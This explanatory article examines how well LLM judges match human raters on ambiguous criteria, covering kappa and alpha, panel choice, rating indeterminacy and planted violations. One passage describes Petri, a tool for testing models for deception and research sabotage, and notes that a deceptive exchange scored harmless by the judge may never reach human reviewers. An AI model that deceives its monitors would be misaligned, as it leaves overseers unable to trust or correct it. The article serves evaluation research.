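# Can LLM judges match human experts on ambiguous quality criteria?

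## What an LLM judge is and what it is compared with

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score or label an item against a stated criterion. The item may be an essay, a chatbot's reply, a web design or the record of an AI agent's work. The criterion is a quality such as coherence, accuracy or honesty. Researchers and companies use LLM judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. They can also use one model for many tasks without retraining it, because the criterion is written in the prompt in ordinary language. But someone has to check the judge's verdicts, usually by comparing them with labels from another source.

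Here is an invented prompt for checking a shop's replies to its customers:

> Criterion: the reply must not be condescending.
>
> Reply: "Your parcel left us on 31 June. As I explained last time, delivery takes five days, which most customers manage to work out from the confirmation email."
>
> Answer "violation" or "no violation", then give your reason in one sentence.

A violation is a place where an item fails a criterion. A judge might return "violation" here because the last clause implies that the customer is slower than other people.

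This prompt asks for a label on a single item, while others ask for a score. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave their judges a question, a system's answer and a reference answer, and asked for a score of 0 (no alignment with the reference), 2 (partial alignment) or 4 (exact alignment). The order of the two answers can sway a judge, so the researchers ran the prompt in both orders, divided each score by 4 and took the mean. For example, scores of 4 and 2 become 0.75.

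In pairwise choice, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. People use this form to collect preferences for training models, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), whereas grading and educational feedback need an absolute score for each item. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either candidate is acceptable, since the less condescending of two replies may still be condescending. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions listwise judging, which compares several candidates at once.

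A judge can also list violations, quoting each passage that fails the criterion and explaining why. A list gives more information than a single label and leaves more room for disagreement. For example, a judge and a person may both call the reply above condescending, but one may point to "As I explained last time" and the other to the remark about most customers.

### Checkable and ambiguous criteria

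The shop's reply also gives a wrong date, since June has only 30 days, as anyone can check on a calendar. Accuracy of dates is a checkable criterion, meaning that when two people disagree about it, one of them has made a mistake and they can find out which.

A criterion is ambiguous when competent people can apply it differently to the same item. Condescension is an example. One reader may take "As I explained last time" as a put-down, while another takes it as a plain reference to an earlier message, even though both are fluent, attentive and experienced in customer service. An ambiguous criterion can still have clear cases, since nearly everyone would call "Try reading more slowly" condescending. The difficulty is with contested items, the ones on which raters diverge.

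People agree closely when a criterion is easy to check. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used trivia questions so that they could study LLM judges without human disagreement getting in the way. The judges had to answer in one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Three people marked a sample of the same kind of answers, and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

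Agreement between LLM judges and people also tends to fall as the criterion becomes more subjective. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. Agreement was 78–84% on whether the work addressed the requirements and 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. Agreement may have been lower on clarity because the experts disagreed more with each other about it, which would lower any judge's score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps test this explanation because it used the same items, five judges and three people for every criterion. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective criteria. The shortfall on subjective criteria therefore remains after allowing for disagreement among the people, although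 three people is a small panel.

### Planted labels and human labels

Researchers need a reference to check a judge against. One option is to plant violations, which means inserting them into items on purpose so that their presence is known in advance. The planted label is the record of whether someone inserted a violation into an item, and many papers call it ground truth. *Tampered ML* (2026), for example, inserts a realistic flaw into experiment designs from published papers and tests whether models can detect it. Human reviewers check that the flaw is real and consequential.

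A planted label records whether someone deliberately inserted a violation into an item. This is enough to establish that a date is wrong, but not that a remark is condescending, because readers may not find it condescending even if it was intended that way. The label also marks an unaltered item as clean, even if the item contains a violation that nobody inserted.

The other option is to ask people. A panel is the group who rated the items, and researchers often combine its ratings into a pooled label by taking the mean, median or majority. The choice of panel can matter a lot. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers who had rated the same summaries.

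These references allow three comparisons:

- Judge with planted label: how well the judge's verdicts match the record of what somebody inserted.
- Judge with human: how well they match a person's verdicts, or a panel's pooled label.
- Human with human: how well the raters match one another on the same items.

Agreement between a judge and people is easier to interpret when compared with agreement among the people themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both for 90 AI model responses, each of which two people had checked for a stated violation. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and within 0.05 of that among the people themselves. The judge therefore looks about as consistent with these people as they are with one another, at least on this set of violations. A reader who saw only the 86.7%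 might conclude that the judge makes many mistakes.

### How to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can make raters look far more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two people each read 100 replies and flag 10 as condescending, and 5 of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%. But if each had flagged 10 replies at random, they would still agree on 82% on average, because the probability that both flag a given reply is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the probability that both pass it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

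Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Kappa can also be calculated from disagreements. The two people disagreed on 10 replies, where chance would have produced 18 disagreements, and 1 − 10/18 is again 0.44.

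Counting disagreements also explains why kappa is lower when violations are rare. In every case in the table, the two raters flag the same number of replies as each other out of 100, and they agree on 90. When almost every reply is clean, raters who flagged replies at random would seldom disagree, so the same 10 disagreements are a larger fraction of the number expected by chance.

| Replies each rater flags | Replies both flag | Percent agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
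|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

This effect occurs in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary examiners who judged from dogs' eyes whether the animals were fit to breed. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because almost all the dogs passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. They warn against comparing kappas across studies in which the condition's prevalence differs. This warning applies to planted violations, since a researcher may plant them in half the items while natural violations occur in one in fifty.

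A low kappa can still reflect real disagreement. In the worked example, the two people agreed on only 5 of the 15 replies that at least one of them had flagged. Similarly, when agreement was calculated separately for each category, the examiners reached 94% on passes but 22% on failures. If the rare category is the one that matters, the 88% is more misleading than the kappa. Papers often label kappa values of 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial", but Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

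Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a small disagreement on a scale (a 4 against a 5) as less serious than a large one. It estimates chance disagreement from all the ratings pooled together rather than from each rater's ratings separately. For the two people above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The two measures differ more when one rater flags far more items than the other.

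Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Suppose people give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both correlations are 1 even though the judge scores every essay one point lower than the people do, because a constant gap doesn't affect correlation.

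This is why Han and colleagues measured agreement as well as correlation. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 correlated with the human consensus at 0.80 or above. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, which required a judge's kappa with the human raters to be at least close to the kappa among the raters themselves, about 0.80 on average. The other nine judges' scores rose and fell with the human scores but did not match them closely enough.

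How much a judge's harshness matters depends on what the judge is used for. Thakur and colleagues compare a harsh judge to a very strict teacher, whose marks are too low but may still put the students in the right order. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, found a similar pattern when comparing a judge with a human annotator on answers to geographic questions. The two ranked the tested configurations almost identically by error rate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. On individual answers kappa was 0.62–0.72, and when the two disagreed the judge chose the more severe label 65% of the time. This judge would be good enough for picking the best configuration, but its severity is a problem for anyone who wants to know how often a system makes things up.

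### When the comparisons pull apart

Suppose a team takes 200 replies, plants condescending remarks in half of them, and measures kappa for all three comparisons. These figures are invented:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Judge with planted label | 0.80 |
| Judge with human | 0.45 |
| Human with human | 0.50 |

The judge matches the team's record of inserted remarks much better than it matches the people, who don't match one another very well either. Perhaps the people read quickly and missed remarks that the judge caught. Perhaps they noticed the remarks but didn't consider them condescending, because their standard differs from the team's. Or the inserted remarks may be easy to spot for an incidental reason, such as a shift in style where the new sentence begins, in which case the 0.80 would reflect little understanding of condescension. The three figures are compatible with any of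 these explanations or a mixture of them.

If the people overlooked violations, adjusting the judge to match them would teach it to overlook the same ones. If the standards differ, somebody has to decide which one the judge should apply, and more data won't settle that. If the planted violations are easy to spot, the judge may score far below 0.80 on natural ones.

Accurate judging matters more when the items are records of what AI systems do. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models for misaligned behavior, such as deception. One model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to evaluate whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

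The criteria in such tests can be very short. *Customize judge*, a tutorial for Petri, gives "Rate deceptive behavior across the interaction" as its example for deception. Competent people could disagree about whether that covers a convenient omission, or a confident guess that turns out to be wrong.

Developers compare models on measures of this broad kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behavior in an automated audit. If a judge produces the scores in such a comparison, scoring every model equally harshly would not change their order, but scoring one model's way of writing more harshly could reverse a slight difference.

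Judges also influence which transcripts people read. In Petri, as Anthropic describes it, judges score each conversation on several dimensions and pass the most concerning ones to human reviewers. A reviewer can overrule a false alarm but may never see a deceptive exchange that the judge scored as harmless.

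## What a panel of human raters measures

Before comparing an LLM judge with people, researchers have to choose the raters, write their instructions and decide whether they may see one another's scores. Each of these choices can change the labels. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports ratings of the same items under two sets of choices, so its data show how much the choices can matter.

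Sixteen automatic systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (the sentences build into an organized whole), consistency (the facts match the article), fluency (each sentence reads well) and relevance (only the important content is included). Consistency is close to checkable, but relevance is more ambiguous because readers can disagree about what is important in an article.

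Five crowdworkers scored each summary. The researchers hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted only people in the US, the UK or Australia with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. Pay averaged $12 an hour. The three expert raters had written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. "Expert" therefore meant knowledge of summarization research rather than professional experience editing news.

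Both panels received the same instructions, but the crowdworkers rated once and the experts rated twice. In the second round, the experts rechecked summaries on which their scores differed by more than two points. If two experts roughly agreed, only the third rechecked the summary; otherwise all three did. They could see one another's earlier scores. After the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. After the second, the experts' alpha was 0.71. Some of the increase must come from corrected slips, and some may come from experts moving toward their colleagues' scores. Fabbri and colleagues saw this risk and asked the experts to stay critical, but alpha does not distinguish correction from conformity.

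Raters given identical instructions may also fail to separate the criteria. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) tried the same four criteria with its own annotators and found agreement of about zero, apparently because they struggled to tell the criteria apart. It kept only coherence and consistency.

### One judge, two panels

The last column of this table shows that the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, even though their correlations with Narayanan's judge are very low. The judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Each figure is a correlation with the mean score of a panel or of its remaining members.

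| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowd raters could not have predicted one another at 0.6 if they had clicked at random. The three experts predict the crowd's scores no better than the judge does, so a weak judge isn't the explanation either. Narayanan also ran smaller models from the same family. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, to 0.55 for the largest, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

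SummEval exists to compare summarization systems, so Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's scores depends on which system wrote the summary. For the experts, the share was 18–34%, depending on the criterion. For the crowd, it was about 1%, as would be expected if the scores were assigned at random. The crowd tended to give similar scores to the 16 summaries of an article, whichever systems had written them. The article accounted for 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

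This still leaves most of the agreement among the crowdworkers unexplained. Summary length doesn't explain it, because length has a correlation below 0.1 with the crowd's scores on every criterion. Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a general impression of a summary influences all four scores. If that were the cause, the crowd's overall scores should at least follow the experts', but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between them.

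Narayanan leaves the cause open. One possibility is a clerical error that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right article. Crowdworkers would then still agree with one another, and their scores would still vary by article, but the scores would no longer depend on which system produced the summary or agree with the experts' scores. This is a guess, and testing it would require the original collection records.

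### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether the raters agree with one another and whether another group recruited in the same way would give similar scores. Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Suppose five people rate a shop's replies for condescension, but each is really reacting to whether the customer got a refund. They will agree closely and their mean score will be reliable, but it will be nearly worthless as a measure of condescension.

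Averaging makes a panel more reliable because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

Two crowdworkers' ratings of coherence correlate at 0.49, so the mean of five has a reliability of 5 × 0.49 / (1 + 4 × 0.49) ≈ 0.83. Two experts' ratings correlate at 0.56, so the mean of three has a reliability of 0.79, slightly lower than the crowd's.

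Researchers sometimes correct a judge's correlation for noise in the human labels by dividing it by the square root of the panel's reliability. Here the correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033. It adjusts for random error, but not for a panel that consistently measures something other than the intended quality.

None of this establishes that the experts are right. In some of the published examples their ratings do look better, at least on consistency. One summary of a story about a royal guard who slipped states that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and gave an accurate summary of the same story 5.0, while the crowdworkers gave them 3.4 and 3.8. But Fabbri and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, and factual errors are the easiest kind of case to judge. We can't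 tell from such examples whose judgment of relevance is better.

Narayanan's result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. The judge's prompt also described the criteria in different words from those the raters had seen. More importantly, only the experts had a second round, in which they went back over their outlying scores. The crowdworkers might have come closer to the experts if they had done the same. Narayanan therefore warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work.

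In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found a similar split in machine translation, in a study Narayanan also cites. They had professional translators re-rate translations that crowdworkers had already scored, and the two sets of ratings ranked the translation systems quite differently. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more than the crowdworkers did. The SummEval split is therefore unlikely to be just an accident of one dataset, though nobody knows how common such splits are. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found only SummEval suitable for this comparison on individual items. Many of the others had no separate groups of raters or included only merged ratings.

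### Experts who disagree with one another

Experts don't necessarily apply the same standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals generated by AI systems from patents. Three were natural language processing (NLP) researchers, and six worked in the IT industry. The six scoring criteria included technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Lin's team then tried to get a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to give the same scores as a particular expert, and tested it on 438 proposals.

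Without examples from the experts, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 2% of the time and another's 34% of the time. The researchers then tried showing the model a few of each expert's scores, fine-tuning it on them, and editing a small part of the model. Even with the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%.

The experts had also written down how they assigned scores. When the researchers added these written criteria to the information used for editing, accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't fully state the rules they follow. They add that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, and may have described a tidier process than the one they had used. A simpler possibility is that an 8-billion-parameter model makes poor use of such descriptions.

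The experts were not fully consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are all exact eighths, which suggests that the sample was very small.

Lin and colleagues interpret their results as showing that accuracy falls as criteria become more subjective. Averaged over experts, accuracy was 36% on technical validity, which a reader can mostly judge from the proposal, and 4% on innovativeness, which takes outside knowledge and taste. But the 4% needs another explanation, because a model guessing at random among the five levels of innovativeness would be right 20% of the time. To do much worse than that, a model has to be systematically wrong, for example by always scoring too high.

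Agreement among the experts doesn't follow the gradient either. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, measured it using 3,109 scores for 307 ideas from the same competition. All the experts had at least five years of experience in the field and used the same rubric. For the NLP ideas, they agreed moderately on innovativeness (alpha = 0.33), where Lin and colleagues' model did worst, and no better than chance on technical validity (alpha = −0.03), where it did best. A judge's failure to match experts is therefore poor evidence that a criterion is ambiguous, unless someone has also measured whether the experts agree with one another.

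Alpha was also near zero or negative on specificity, competitive advantage and need validity. Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts nonetheless share a rough sense of which ideas are strong. For each pair of experts, they listed the ideas that each had scored above their own median, then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was higher than alpha in many cases, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because the overlap is well above zero even by chance. If two people each pick half the ideas at random, on average their picks will share a quarter of the ideas and together cover three quarters, for an overlap of about 0.33. Several of the reported overlaps are between 0.33 and 0.43.

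Hirota and colleagues' better evidence that the experts' disagreement reflects real standards comes from a test with LLM judges. They gave the judges either an expert's own past scores or other people's. If the disagreement were random, the expert's own scores would predict that expert's next score no better than other people's would. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, alpha between judge and expert on need validity was 0.40 with the expert's own history and 0.19 with other people's. On market size, it was 0.26 and 0.05. The expert's own history didn't help on competitive advantage, where both figures were slightly negative.

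In one case, an expert gave 2 out of 5 for innovativeness to an idea for customizing hospital record software for each user's role. The judge given that expert's history also gave 2, while the judge given other experts' histories gave 4, though both judges described the idea in similar terms. The first judge had learned the expert's stricter standard for how new an idea must be to earn a high score. An expert can be consistently strict in this way and still change a score by a point from one month to the next.

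### Information or carelessness

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement among raters carries information about the items, though the usual practice is to average it away as noise. They asked people which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were in short supply. Answers were split between "treats" and "prevents", because the sentence only hints at what antibiotics do. A majority vote would have given each sentence a single label and hidden this difference.

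Aroyo and Welty also doubted the common remedy of writing more detailed guidelines to reduce disagreement. They cite guidelines that treat locations as fixed, so that a sentence about someone who has left Washington to escape the chaos there counts as placing that person in Washington. Annotators who follow this rule will all choose the same label even though many of them think it is wrong, which makes the labels more reliable but less valid.

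The other remedy is to hire experts. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. They also tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express it, whereas the crowdworkers read more literally. The experts' knowledge hindered them because the task was to judge what the sentences expressed. This doesn't make crowdworkers better in general, and Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" goes much further than their evidence. The weaker claim that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading is enough to explain the examples.

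In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold. The term covers only plausible differences, and Plank counts slips of attention as errors. Plank urges researchers to publish each rater's labels as well as the pooled ones so that others can study the variation, but considered how to separate variation from error still an open problem. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on data labeling from 2020 to 2025 and criticized the field for still treating disagreement as technical noise.

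But some of the disagreement among raters is noise. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much by asking people to check their own work. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first statement made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, with the names removed, and marked whether each explanation made sense.

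The annotators rejected 11% of their own earlier explanations. In one pair, a newspaper's price for printed inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece according to the first statement, and inserts can cost as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected the label because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. When the researchers removed the labels that annotators no longer supported, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8.

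Carelessness explained part of the disagreement in this case, but much of it remained. The proportions won't carry over to other tasks. The researchers drew their pairs from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the remaining variation is probably higher than usual. And because the annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, some of the rejected labels may be defensible readings that an annotator gave up after a colleague persuaded them.

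Researchers can treat disagreement as informative and still discard some ratings, as Aroyo and Welty do. They set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for a hard batch, and then flag workers who disagree with nearly everyone nearly all the time. This catches people who click at random, but it could also remove a rater who consistently applies an unusual standard.

### When more than one rating is correct

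Even a single careful rater may find more than one rating reasonable, because context is missing or the criterion is vague. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

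Suppose 100 people rate the reply "As I explained last time, delivery takes five days" for condescension. Here are two hypothetical ways their opinions could be distributed. In the second, 30 people accept either answer, and they split evenly when they have to choose.

| | Only "violation" is reasonable | Only "no violation" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Choose "violation" when forced | Accept "violation" |
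|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is decided | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Some accept either | 25 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 55 |

Under forced choice, both cases get 40 votes for "violation" and 60 for "no violation", so the pooled label is "no violation" for both and nobody can tell them apart from the votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices.

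If the shop wants to rewrite any reply that at least half of its readers could reasonably find condescending, it should leave this reply alone in the first case and rewrite it in the second.

Using the forced-choice majority as the standard can also change which judge looks best. Suppose the shop has 100 replies: 40 are plainly condescending, 40 are plainly fine, and 20 are borderline, like the second row of the table. Judge A flags only the 40 plainly condescending ones, and judge B flags those and the 20 borderline ones. A team that validated its judges in the usual way, against the forced-choice majority, would pick A, which scores 100% to B's 80%. But B matches the shop's actual policy on all 100 replies, while A matches it on only 80.

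Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. In the worst case they found, the judge that looked best on forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than the one their own method selected. But they had only people's forced choices, not their response sets, which they simulated by varying the share of people who chose the negative option but would also have accepted the positive one.

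Their case study on toxic comments shows how much a model's measured agreement with human raters depends on this assumption. The policy was to remove a comment if at least half of the raters would accept "toxic". If none of the raters who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as the human panel on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% of them would have accepted it, agreement was 55% for Claude and 84% for Mistral. At 40%, it was 42% for Claude and 100% for Mistral.

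Mistral Small wins in that last case because it calls nearly every comment toxic and, under that assumption, nearly every comment counts as toxic. This doesn't make it an impressive judge. Raising the assumed share can only turn human decisions from "keep" to "remove", so Mistral Small's match could rise from 6% to 100% only if nearly all the human decisions turned. The study shows that the choice of judge can depend on how people handle borderline items, but not how often it does in practice. The real share is unknown, and the researchers base their support for values of 30% or more on how two of the models behaved.

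Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Unlike the rule about Washington, this makes the task more precise without making raters endorse a label they doubt. Where that isn't possible, researchers can ask for response sets, although these take raters more effort. If a dataset already has forced choices, researchers can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then use it to estimate the remaining response sets. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

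## How violations are planted and how they differ from natural ones

Suppose the shop's team wants 100 condescending replies to test its judge on. The staff seldom write such replies, and someone would have to read thousands of messages to find enough of them, so the team makes its own. Studies differ in the details, but planting usually goes like this:

1. Choose a clean item, such as a polite reply from the shop's files.
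2. Specify the violation, such as a remark implying that the customer is slow.
3. Have a person or a model insert it.
4. Check that the altered reply still looks like something the shop might send, and that the remark really is condescending.
5. Discard the replies that fail the check, and perhaps also those in which the remark is too easy to find.
6. Record the label, often with the position of the remark and a short explanation.

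The team then knows how many remarks it inserted and where, even if no reader notices them. A human panel can't provide this information. But most of these steps also make the planted replies less like natural ones, and some introduce labeling errors.

### Clean items that aren't clean

Since an unaltered reply counts as clean, a judge that flags a put-down everyone else overlooked will have a false alarm on its record.

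Data from OpenAI give a rough idea of how often this could happen. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique ChatGPT's answers. They ran it on answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

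The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much people overlook, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, and reading a critique can persuade a reviewer that a sound answer is flawed. But even if only 6 of 100 supposedly clean items contain violations, a perfect judge will seem to raise 6 false alarms.

When Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine learning papers for *FLAWS*, a model that reported a genuine mistake instead of the planted one would get no credit. They therefore used papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, reasoning that peer-reviewed papers are generally of higher quality. They also let each model return up to ten passages and counted a success if any contained the planted error, so a model could report a genuine mistake and still get credit for finding the planted one. But the scores don't show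 whether the other passages were false alarms or real mistakes.

### Choosing and inserting the violation

A test with planted violations covers only the kinds that somebody thought of planting. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, studied judges that compare a radiology report with an expert's reference report. They had GPT-4.1 plant one to three errors at a time, either all false findings, such as a liver lesion that the patient doesn't have, or all omissions. This choice is sensible because these were the most frequent types of error in a set of expert-annotated reports, but it leaves out other errors that matter to patients, such as naming the wrong side of the body.

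The judges' main prompts also included both types in a list of six error categories, so the judges were looking for the same errors that GPT-4.1 was instructed to make. The effect could be larger with an ambiguous criterion. Suppose the shop's team writes "a remark implying that the customer is slow" in both the planting prompt and the judging prompt, while its human raters read only "the reply must not be condescending". The judge then has a definition that the raters lack, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how well it understands condescension.

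Xi and colleagues had a model extract the main claims from each paper and then write one error to undermine each claim, instead of working from a fixed list of error types. This produces errors that suit the paper, and it works for theoretical papers as well as experimental ones. But it leaves out mistakes that don't threaten a main claim.

A planted violation also tends to sit in one place, because changing a sentence is easier than rewriting a whole item. Natural violations can be spread out. A customer may find a reply condescending because it explains four obvious things in a row, even if no single explanation would bother anyone. McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs in code can also extend over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but they didn't investigate such bugs.

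A planted error can contradict text that was left unedited. One of the examples that Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 to follow is a report on an abdominal scan that first calls the liver normal "in size and attenuation" (roughly, its density on the scan). The planted sentence, which comes after the findings on the pancreas, spleen and adrenal glands, reports a low-density lesion in the liver. A reader could tell that something was wrong without knowing anything about the patient. This clue made little difference in their experiment because the judges could compare the altered report with the original, but it could inflate scores in a test without a reference. Xi and colleagues tried to avoid such clues by letting the model change several passages to plant a single error, and their human annotators found no surface inconsistencies in the altered papers they checked.

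People and models asked to plant violations may also choose obvious ones. In preliminary experiments, Xi and colleagues found that models sometimes made superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the researchers had to revise the prompt to require a conceptual flaw. Similarly, people asked to write something condescending might write "Try reading more slowly" more often than the subtler "As I explained last time".

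### The planter's reading of an ambiguous criterion

When someone plants "As I explained last time" in a reply, the label shows only that they find the phrase condescending or expect others to. The planter is in effect one more rater, but one whose opinion is correct by definition in the test.

Suppose an unusually sensitive planter inserts 100 remarks they consider condescending, and typical customers would agree about 60 of them. A judge that applies the planter's standard scores 100% on these items, while one that applies the customers' standard scores 60%, even though the second judge would be more useful to the shop.

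One remedy is to show the altered replies to a panel and keep only those that the panel also finds condescending. This protects against a planter with unusual judgment, but it requires the human labels that planting was supposed to replace. It also removes contested replies. If the team keeps only the replies that all five panel members call condescending, the labels will be clean, but the test will cover only clear cases.

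Checkable criteria suffer less from this, because a violation such as a subtle bug can be hard to find yet undeniable once someone points it out. With condescension, the remarks that readers miss are often the ones they would argue about if someone pointed them out. There are exceptions, such as a remark that is insulting only to a reader who remembers an earlier message. But a team that wants planted violations to be both subtle and indisputable will find this harder with condescension than with code.

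### Checking and filtering

Checks catch many badly planted violations, but not all. In the radiology study, GPT-4.1 assessed whether each of its own changes was anatomically and clinically plausible, given the type of scan and the part of the body. If a change failed, the model tried again up to five times, and the researchers excluded the report if none of the retries passed. An expert then read 100 of the altered cases and found 6 implausible.

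Xi and colleagues filtered much more heavily because they wanted errors that were hard to find. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors, and each model filtered the errors it had inserted. The table gives the number of errors left after each stage.

| Stage | Inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Inserted by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Drop invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
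| Drop errors that the model considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Drop edits that don't match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Drop errors that the model can find itself | 1,560 | 632 |
| Drop papers that fail to compile as PDFs | 1,287 | 468 |

GPT 5 dismissed 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini dismissed 16% of its own. GPT 5 may have written easier errors, or it may have applied "too easy", itself an ambiguous criterion, more broadly.

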